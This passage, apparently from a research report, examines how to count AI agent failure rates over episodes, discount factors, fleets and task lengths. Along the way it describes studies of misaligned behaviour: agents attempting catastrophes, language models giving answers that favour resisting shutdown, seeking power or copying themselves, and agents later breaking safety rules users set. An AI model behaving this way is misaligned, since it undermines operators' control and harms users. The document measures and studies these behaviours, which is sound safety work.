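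The network blocked every catastrophe in Pong, but the agent kept attempting them at a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per frame, or 10⁻² per episode. Dividing the second rate by the first gives roughly 1,000 frames per episode. Both rates are rounded to a power of ten, so the true length could easily be two or three times larger or smaller. Episode length also changes with the agent's skill, because a game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and a strong player gets there sooner.

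The rate per frame was more useful for planning human oversight. Early in training, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames. The person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours. At the later rate of one in 100,000 frames, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days, however the frames were divided into games.

Part of the later rate came from continued learning. The agent attempted catastrophes in about 1.2% of episodes with learning switched on and about 0.3% with it switched off. When it always chose its most probable action instead of choosing partly at random, the rates were 7.9% with learning and zero without. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting how bad catastrophes are because it so rarely experienced the penalty. A rate measured while an agent is still learning therefore may not hold for the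 finished policy.

### Discounting as a hidden episode length

Reinforcement learning can do without an episode length by discounting. At γ = 0.99, each step counts for 1% less than the one before, so even an endless sum of rewards or costs stays finite. But the choice of γ then determines how much of the future counts.

Suppose an agent fails for good with the same hazard h at every step. It survives the first t steps with probability (1 − h)ᵗ and fails at the next one with probability h, and that failure has weight γᵗ. Adding up all the possibilities gives

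h + γ(1 − h)h + γ²(1 − h)²h + … = h / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

The same formula describes an agent without discounting whose episode ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, and so lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. A discounted failure probability is therefore the ordinary probability of failing within an episode of random length, and the designer sets the average length by choosing γ.

For a hazard of one in 10,000 steps, the results are as follows.

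| Discount factor γ | Mean hidden episode (steps) | At ten decisions a second | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 second | 0.0010 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 seconds | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.7 minutes | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 0.50 |
| 1 (no discounting) | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 |

With a limit of 1%, this agent passes at γ = 0.99 but exceeds the limit by a factor of nine at γ = 0.999. At ten decisions a second, it fails after 17 minutes on average. Over a million steps, or about 28 hours, its chance of avoiding failure is less than 10⁻⁴³.

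Discount factors as low as 0.99 are common. Thomas and colleagues used that value in all their experiments, and Saunders and colleagues used it for their Atari agents. Researchers usually choose it to help the agent learn, which it can do well. For Hopper, which takes a million steps in about two hours, 0.99 corresponds to a hidden episode of less than a second.

Discounting also reduces the weight an agent gives to the later consequences of an early mistake. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty must be to make an irrecoverable mistake unattractive, if the agent receives the penalty at every step after the accident. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough for accidents that follow within ten steps of the mistake. For accidents up to 500 steps away, the penalty has to exceed 151. A penalty tuned on accidents that follow quickly could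 be too small to deter mistakes that lead to accidents much later.

The one good reason to discount a catastrophe is that an operator may retire the agent at any time. If this happens with probability 1 − γ after each step, the discounted figure is the probability of a failure before retirement. For an agent that makes ten decisions a second and has an expected working life of a year, γ would be about 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁹. Without this chance of retirement, discounting treats a death tomorrow as less serious than one today, which few regulators would accept.

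### Tasks that never end

A power-grid controller has no final step, so its designer might limit the long-run average cost per step instead of the total. This average requires neither an episode length nor a discount factor. Ray and colleagues list it among the usual objectives in reinforcement learning, alongside discounted sums and totals over a fixed horizon.

The episode total, the discounted total and the average per step are easy to compare when cost accumulates steadily. An average cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over a 1,000-step episode. The discounted total is 0.025/(1 − γ), which is 2.5 at γ = 0.99 and 25 at γ = 0.999. Only the average per step stays the same whichever horizon or discount factor the designer chooses.

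Ray and colleagues also use the average cost per step to judge safety over a whole training run, because it lets them compare runs of different lengths. They acknowledge that the average over a long run can hide a bad start. Suppose an agent trains for ten million steps, and one step in ten is unsafe during the first million but one in 100 afterwards. Its average is 0.019, within the limit of 0.025, even though its rate was four times the limit for the first million steps.

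Average cost per step is a poor measure of failures that can happen only once. If an accident destroys a robot and has a cost of 1, the average over n steps is at most 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, however dangerous the robot was. If the designer instead assigns a cost of 1 to every step after the accident, the average approaches 1 for any robot with a constant hazard above zero, however long it usually survives. The hazard per step is a better measure of such accidents because it describes the robot while it is still working.

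### Splitting a failure budget over a horizon

A designer who accepts a certain chance of failure over a whole run can divide it among the steps. Banerjee and Raju (2026) do this in *CENTRY*, a proposed system for monitoring and regulating AI in operation. CENTRY would estimate the risk from the AI's datasets, hardware and models. Each source has a maximum acceptable risk, and exceeding any of these maximums is a violation.

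Banerjee and Raju want the chance of any violation in the next T steps to be at most δ. The simplest way is to give every source the same share at every step:

δ / (3T).

There are 3T shares, so by the union bound the total chance is at most δ. With δ = 1% and T = 1,000 steps, each share is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶.

A reader needs to know T to interpret that share. If an agent uses 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ for each source at every step, the bound is 1% over 1,000 steps, 10% over 10,000 steps, and 100% over 100,000 steps, at which point it guarantees nothing.

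Longer horizons also require more accurate estimates. CENTRY can only estimate the probability of a violation, so Banerjee and Raju subtract the largest possible estimation error from each share. If the error exceeds the share, no estimate is low enough to pass. The error could be no more than about three in a million at T = 1,000, and three in a billion at T = 1,000,000. It is hard to see how anyone would check that last level of accuracy on a system in use.

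An operator could avoid tiny shares by renewing the budget every 1,000 steps, but the risks would still add up from one period to the next. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' algorithm makes a similar division by multiplying the unused part of its failure limit by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, to get a threshold for a single action. At γ = 0.99, this is the same as dividing the unused part evenly among 100 steps.

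When operation has no end, equal shares shrink to zero, and Banerjee and Raju prove a different kind of guarantee. If regulation reliably pushes excessive risk back down, CENTRY's risk ratings exceed their limits by only a small amount on average in the long run. Under stronger conditions, this excess approaches zero, although violations may never stop. Neither result limits the chance that a violation ever occurs, so neither is enough when a single violation would be catastrophic.

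### Candidate episodes for language-model agents

Banerjee and Raju include language models among the systems that CENTRY would monitor, and they assume that these systems operate continually. Many language-model agents stop and start, but they do so on several timescales at once. Suppose a personal assistant handles email and files for a year and keeps notes about its user in a memory that lasts between sessions. It takes five turns to complete a task, does four tasks in a session and has 250 sessions before its owner erases the memory. If each turn has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, the assistant's error rate per episode could be any of the following, depending on what counts as an episode.

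| Episode | Start and end | Turns | Chance of at least one serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | From a user's message to the agent's reply | 1 | 0.01% |
| Task | From a request to its completion or abandonment | 5 | 0.05% |
| Session | From an empty conversation to its closing | 20 | 0.2% |
| Memory lifetime | From the first saved note to the erasing of the memory | 5,000 | 39% |

Turns are the easiest to count, because every message leaves a record. But one turn may involve a single sentence and another hundreds of tool calls, so an agent that starts doing more work per turn will appear less safe. Counting by the turn also separates causes from their effects in later turns, so a turn-by-turn review could miss a leak like the one through the public folder.

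The task is closest to what the user wants, and it allows a comparison with a person doing the same job. Its boundaries are less clear because a user may change a request halfway through. A developer can also lower the failure rate per task by logging each subtask separately. Some harm appears only after the agent has reported success, much as Hopper would have fallen just after its time ran out. An assistant might finish setting up a website and leave the administrator's password in a public file. The evaluator would have to keep watching for days or weeks after the task to count that failure.

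Sessions are closer to independent trials than tasks are, because closing a conversation removes most of what the agent was working with. Within a session, a misunderstanding at the start can affect every later task. However, the operator decides when a session closes, which might be after ten idle minutes or after a month. The operator might also replace a long conversation with a summary that preserves the original misunderstanding.

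When an assistant has permanent memory, even closing the session resets it only partially. Suppose 100 people each use such an assistant for 250 sessions. One assistant saves a false note that a certain folder contains only old copies, and it deletes important files from that folder in 30 later sessions. The other 99 make no serious errors. The failure rate is 30 in 25,000 sessions, or 0.12%. If sessions were independent, that rate would predict errors in about 26 of the 100 assistants, but only one makes any.

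The memory lifetime is therefore the right episode for estimating how many users will suffer a loss, but it is also the hardest to test. In this example, one complete lifetime takes 250 sessions, so 25,000 sessions provide only 100 lifetimes. Simulated users could speed up testing if their requests built up a memory as varied as a real one. If the owner never erases the memory, the episode never ends, and the developer has to choose a period, such as a year of use, and state the chance of a serious error within it.

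## The case for counting over the whole fleet

An email assistant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking its owner's passwords in a year may seem safe enough to that owner. If ten million people use it, it will leak about 1,000 people's passwords every year, and banks and the police will have to deal with all of those leaks.

Advocates of counting over the whole fleet, meaning all copies of an agent in operation at the same time, conclude that a safety target should limit this total. Calculating it takes one multiplication:

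expected failures = number of copies × exposure per copy × failure rate.

The driving agent that fails on one decision in a billion has a failure rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If it drives one car for ten hours a day, it will fail once every 7.6 years on average. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would drive 3.65 million hours a year and fail about 131 times.

This expected number is one measure of aggregate risk. The other is the chance that at least one copy fails in a stated period, which also depends on whether copies tend to fail together.

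### A fixed yearly budget

Suppose a regulator will accept B failures a year from a fleet of N cars that each drive t hours a year. The permitted failure rate is then B/(Nt) per hour, which is inversely proportional to the size of the fleet. The rates below assume that each car drives ten hours a day and that B is one failure a year.

| Cars in the fleet | Failures a year at 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | Permitted rate per hour | Permitted rate per decision |
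|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 131 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 100,000 | 13,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 130,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With this budget, the operator could run only seven cars. To run 1,000, it would have to cut the agent's failure rate by a factor of 131, and then halve it each time the fleet doubled.

A per-instance target limits the failure rate of each copy, so the total can still grow with use. Mobileye researchers proposed a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. At that rate, agents doing all 96 billion hours of driving in the United States each year would cause about 96 deaths, compared with about 32,000 at the human rate of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Most people would find it easier to judge whether 96 deaths a year is acceptable than whether 10⁻⁹ per hour is, so it is worth stating the total even when the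 formal limit is hourly.

The choice of period matters too. A fleet with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 39% chance of causing at least one in 50 years. If nobody could repair the harm, a limit over the agent's whole service life would be more informative than a yearly one.

### Aviation's limit and the size of the fleet

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition is also based on an assumed amount of flying. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2024) quotes a calculation that E. Lloyd and W. Tye published in 1982 through Britain's Civil Aviation Authority.

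Like Concorde's regulators, Lloyd and Tye assumed that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic conditions with a combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If 100 aircraft of that type each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly 300,000 hours and have 0.03 catastrophes a year. That is one in about 33 years, which Lloyd and Tye considered close to "virtually never".

Some fleets are now much larger. Ladkin reports 434 Boeing 747s and 1,115 Boeing 787s in service. Boeing has delivered more than 11,000 of its 737s, although some no longer fly. The table repeats the calculation for larger fleets, with the other assumptions unchanged.

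| Aircraft of one type | Flight hours a year | Catastrophes at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300,000 | One in 33 years |
| 434 | 1.3 million | One in 7.7 years |
| 1,115 | 3.3 million | One in 3 years |
| 10,000 | 30 million | Three a year |

Lloyd and Tye's 100 aircraft would fly about ten million hours in 33 years, and a single condition at the limit would have a 1% chance of occurring in that time. Ten thousand aircraft would fly a billion hours, raising the chance to 63%. For a fleet that large, a condition can meet the numerical limit and still be likely to occur during the life of the type, which contradicts the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable".

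Koopman (2024), an engineer who took part in the same discussion, suggests that the limit may now be 10 to 100 times too high if the aim is to avoid any such failure across all aircraft of a type. For 10,000 aircraft, returning to one catastrophe in 33 years would require a limit of 10⁻¹¹ for each condition. Koopman adds that lowering the limit eventually stops helping, because failures that designers did not anticipate become the main danger.

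The limit would allow three catastrophes a year if all 100 conditions were exactly at it, so that figure is not a forecast. The FAA says that its numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because safety in service is still acceptable. It credits that safety to fail-safe design and engineering judgement as well as the numbers. Developers of learned agents have no equally well-tested design rules, so they have more reason to adjust the limit to fleet size.

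### Growing a fleet in stages

A fleet-wide target is hard to verify before the fleet exists. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* notes that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights by 2014, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000.

A simple formula shows how little 1,000 flights can establish. If every failure probability seemed equally likely beforehand, then after r flights without failure, the chance that the next n flights also go well is

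(r + 1) / (r + n + 1).

After 1,000 successful test flights, this chance is 91% for the next 100 flights but only about 0.002% for the next 62 million.

The paper proposes first establishing confidence in only the next six months, when few aircraft will be in service. If those months pass without failure, they provide evidence for a larger fleet in the following six months, and so on. The method also counts evidence that the software contains no faults at all, so it can justify more confidence than the formula does. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme that Bishop and colleagues devised for self-driving cars.

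Growing the fleet in stages limits the damage if an agent turns out to be worse than expected. A company that releases a software agent to a million customers on the first day gives up this protection.

### Forecasting failures from a small test

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand queries and then let it answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of a large deployment from a small test.

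The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model's answers are usually partly random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once, which gives an elicitation probability of 0.001. A tester who looked at a single answer would probably see a refusal and miss the danger.

If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i and the model answers each of n queries once, the aggregate risk is

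1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the Bernoulli formula with a different failure probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found in experiments that aggregate risk can be high even when each query's elicitation probability is low.

In practice, a few rare queries often account for much of the risk, and a small test may contain none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

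−log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line when the score is high. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

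Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the query is ten times rarer. If the straight line holds, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
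| One in 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

A tester who took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the developer should expect about one query that produces a failure at least 10% of the time.

Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random and putting them into the product. They take the common values from the test and the rare ones from the extended line.

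### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They calculated the probability that each query would make a model give a specific harmful answer, then tried to use a small set of queries to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

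Over all the sizes tried, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, for deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a behaviour that did not appear in testing, but too rough to show that a model meets a fixed yearly limit on failures.

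The researchers also studied choices that an agent might face, such as whether to resist being shut down. They gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for its role, along with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. They note that a model's answers may differ from its behaviour in open-ended work.

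Measuring an elicitation probability takes little compute for one specific answer, because it can be calculated from the model's own word probabilities. It takes much more when many different answers would be harmful, because the tester then has to sample repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the compute needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and using the results to estimate the original model's probability.

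### From half a million queries to billions a day

Real deployments are far larger than those in these experiments. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had more than 700 million weekly users. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to an OpenAI executive cited by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

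If messages per user had stayed the same, the total would now be about 4.3 billion a day, or 50,000 a second. The true figure may be higher, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often over time. Even at 50,000 a second, ChatGPT would receive as many messages in ten seconds as the largest deployment that Jones and colleagues simulated received in total.

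At 4.3 billion messages a day, a failure probability of one in a billion per message would produce about four failures a day, or 1,600 a year. Limiting failures to one a year would require a probability of 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ per message. The chatbot gained 200 million weekly users in two months, and under a fixed yearly limit that growth alone would have lowered the permitted probability per message by a sixth.

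A day's messages outnumber a test of 1,000 queries by more than six orders of magnitude, and a year's messages outnumber it by nine. Jones and colleagues tested their method over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect it to work at larger scales because the line has to extend only a little further on a logarithmic plot, but checking this directly would require billions of test queries.

They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and users find new uses for a model.

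The forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a type of prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If the model responds much worse to these prompts than to common ones, a line fitted to the common ones won't predict this.

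Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

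They propose training the model so that its highest scores fit the line better. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. However, they tested the trained models only on the kinds of prompts and tasks covered in training, so the method may not help with a danger that nobody has thought of. These results strongly support treating a fleet-wide forecast as a warning tool and continuing to monitor after release.

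### The case for a rate per copy

A fleet-wide total can be a poor guide for an individual user. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine Vertical, argues that time of exposure "relates best to our lives". If an aircraft has a combined catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, someone who spent 100 years on board would have an 8% chance of a catastrophe. That chance is the same whether the airline owns ten such aircraft or 1,000.

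A fixed budget can also penalize an operator for providing more service. Suppose a driving agent causes 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate, and a regulator allows its fleet ten deaths a year. The fleet reaches that limit after about 300 million hours of driving. Over another 300 million hours, the fleet would cause about ten more deaths, while human drivers would cause about 100. If the limit kept the fleet from driving those extra hours and people drove them instead, about 90 more people would die each year.

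A simple count of failures also doesn't reflect their severity. Koopman notes that a catastrophic car crash kills one or two people on average, while an airliner crash kills 100 to 200. A fleet of cars could therefore have 100 times as many fatal crashes as a fleet of airliners and cause a similar number of deaths.

Koopman also says that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, treats an event as improbable if it is unlikely to happen to a given vehicle. A failure that affects 1% of cars during their lifetimes could qualify, yet it would affect about 10,000 cars in a fleet of a million. The standard's approach makes sense for someone buying one car, but a hospital that treats the injured would need to know the total.

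A company could also evade a fleet-wide limit by dividing its fleet. If a firm with 10,000 cars is limited to one failure a year, splitting it into ten firms with the same limit each would allow the same cars ten failures a year, so each car could fail ten times as often.

Dividing aircraft into types has a similar effect. Derek Jones (2024), another participant in the mailing-list discussion, assumes a world fleet of 25,000 commercial aircraft that each fly five hours a day. At a combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, they would have about 4.6 catastrophes a year. If the fleet were split into 1,000 types of 25 aircraft each, every manufacturer could say that its type would have only one catastrophe in about 220 years. Jones points out that the types together would still have about 4.6 a year.

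A regulator can avoid favouring small firms by setting one failure budget for the whole industry and dividing it in proportion to hours driven or flown. Every operator then has to meet the same hourly rate, however large its fleet. The remaining disagreement is whether that rate should fall as the industry grows. For ordinary car crashes, the case for lowering it is weak when each additional hour of automated driving replaces a more dangerous hour of human driving.

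### Harms that fall on everyone at once

The argument for a rate per copy works only if the people at risk are mainly those near the copy that fails. It does not work for a failure that could harm everyone, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic.

Suppose a chatbot has a one in a trillion chance of causing such a catastrophe with each message. A person who sends 1,300 messages a year has about a one in a billion chance of triggering one that year. But if the chatbot receives 4.3 billion messages a day, the expected number of catastrophes is about 1.6 a year, and if failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 79%. Everyone faces that risk, including people who have never used the chatbot. Even someone who cares only about their own safety therefore has to count failures over the whole fleet.

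A society might accept some additional risk to get the benefits of more service, but those benefits do not justify letting the total risk rise automatically with use. The millionth user may benefit as much as the first, but everyone else bears the added risk, and a catastrophe that destroyed the society would also end the benefits to earlier users.

The fleet must also include copies that belong to different companies. If ten developers each release a model with a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 9.6%. To keep the combined chance below 1%, a regulator would have to divide that limit among all ten developers and reduce each one's share when an eleventh entered the market.

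## Whether the chance of failure stays constant as exposure grows

A thousand one-hour runs of an agent total as many hours as one 1,000-hour run. Multiplying an hourly failure rate by 1,000 predicts the same number of failures for both, but a rate measured over the first hour applies to the 1,000-hour run only if the hazard stays constant. The longer run will have fewer failures than predicted if the hazard falls as the agent works, and more if it rises.

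It is hard to predict whether the hazard of a learned agent will rise or fall during a run. A trained policy does not wear out, but its circumstances change. The conversation gets longer, and early mistakes stay in the files the agent keeps using. But the agent may also learn how a project is organized and make fewer mistakes later.

### How METR measures task length

The most widely used data on how success changes with task length come from METR, a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person typically needs to complete it.

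Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program checks the results. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

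A two-hour horizon measures exposure in human-hours, the time a person would need for the task, rather than the time the agent spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Horizons have grown quickly. METR measured 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that summer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the agent could do nearly every task in the test. METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. By May 2026, METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

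In November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

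The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

### A half-life for agents

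METR's horizons are the task lengths at which agents succeed half the time, which is far too rarely for most safety purposes. Estimating the length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time requires an assumption about how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one, a constant hazard for each minute a person would need to do the task.

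With a constant hazard, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. It plays the same role as the half-life of a radioactive substance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes, would complete half of the tasks of that length, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. Its hazard would be about 1.2% per human-minute.

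Ord's explanation is that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The explanation also implies that agents are poor at recovering from their own mistakes, since a mistake they later fixed would not end the task.

Solving the formula for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

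T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR estimated 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He also fitted the exponential curve to the results of six agents, and it matched them about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

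The human professionals in METR's data did not fit this pattern. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard would have lowered their success rate to 6% at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

### Evidence that the hazard falls

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. This was the Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

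S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k).

The number k is called the shape. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1.

Hamilton's estimates of the shape parameter k were below 1 for every agent and clustered around 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37. The hazard in minute 100 is 40% of the hazard in minute 10 when k is 0.6, and 23% when k is 0.37. Newer agents had a lower hazard than older ones throughout the task, but their k was similar.

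The shape has little effect near the 50% horizon and a large effect far from it. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 6-minute task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

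If the horizon stays at 60 minutes, a falling hazard thus makes success more likely on long tasks and less likely on short ones. A lower k means that more of the failures come early, so the agent has to stop sooner to avoid 99% of them.

The last figure in the table is absurd, because nobody can do any task in 0.04 seconds. It comes from extrapolating a curve far beyond the data used to fit it, and the 3-second figure for agents is somewhat suspect for the same reason.

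Ord was persuaded because the Weibull curve's extra parameter, k, was significantly below 1 for every agent. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. METR's logistic curve, which also has two parameters, fitted slightly better overall than the Weibull curve.

The Weibull and logistic curves nearly agree in the middle, where most of the data are, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord leans slightly toward the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

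METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few defective tasks could distort the result. If one task in 50 were impossible because its checking program was faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98%.

The uncertainty also affects forecasts. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does, or 22 months if the horizons double every 3.6 months. With a shape parameter of 0.6, the lag is about ten doublings, or three years.

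### Longer tasks or harder tasks

METR's data show that agents complete fewer of the long tasks than of the short ones, but not when an agent goes wrong within a task. If an agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks, then 30% of the runs that survive the first hour fail in the second, assuming the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard for the agent as a whole one-hour task. But the two-hour tasks are different tasks, so their first hour might be easier or harder.

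The average hazard can fall over time across a mixture of easy and hard tasks, even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 0.1% per minute on half of its tasks and 5% per minute on the other half. At the start, the average hazard is about 2.6% per minute. After an hour, 95% of the runs on hard tasks have failed, but only 6% of those on easy tasks. Nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so their average hazard is about 0.35% per minute.

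Ord pointed out this possibility in a 2025 footnote. The human curve also mixes people of different ability, so its low shape parameter does not prove that an individual gets more reliable as a task goes on.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the mix of easy and hard tasks matters a lot. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would succeed on only 1.6% of tasks.

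Task difficulty also rises unevenly with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, estimating each task's difficulty for AI separately from the time it takes a person. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

If that flat stretch reflected a hazard rate, an agent that survived the first two minutes would almost never fail in the next 28. More plausibly, METR's 30-minute tasks are not much harder for AI than its two-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also note that for 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement.

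The chance of failure depends on the kind of work as well as its length. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A hazard per human-hour measured on programming tasks would be badly wrong for such work.

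An operator who wants to know whether a running agent has become safer needs to separate these explanations. If the agent recovers from mistakes and learns as it goes, its tenth hour on a task is safer than its first. If the overall hazard falls only because the data mix easy and hard tasks, ten hours of success are evidence that the task is easy, but its hazard was just as low in the first hour.

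Even if the hazard really does fall, it is the hazard of failing to complete a task, and most such failures are not catastrophes. In METR's tests, an agent fails whether it gives up or wrecks the project, and it might pass if it produces a correct program but deletes someone's files along the way. The hazard of catastrophe could therefore rise during a long task while the hazard of ordinary failure fell.

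### A hazard that rises with the history

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied harmful actions by agents that do complete their tasks. GHOST stands for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns". It occurs when a user gives an agent a safety rule, the conversation moves on, and the agent later breaks the rule although nobody has withdrawn it.

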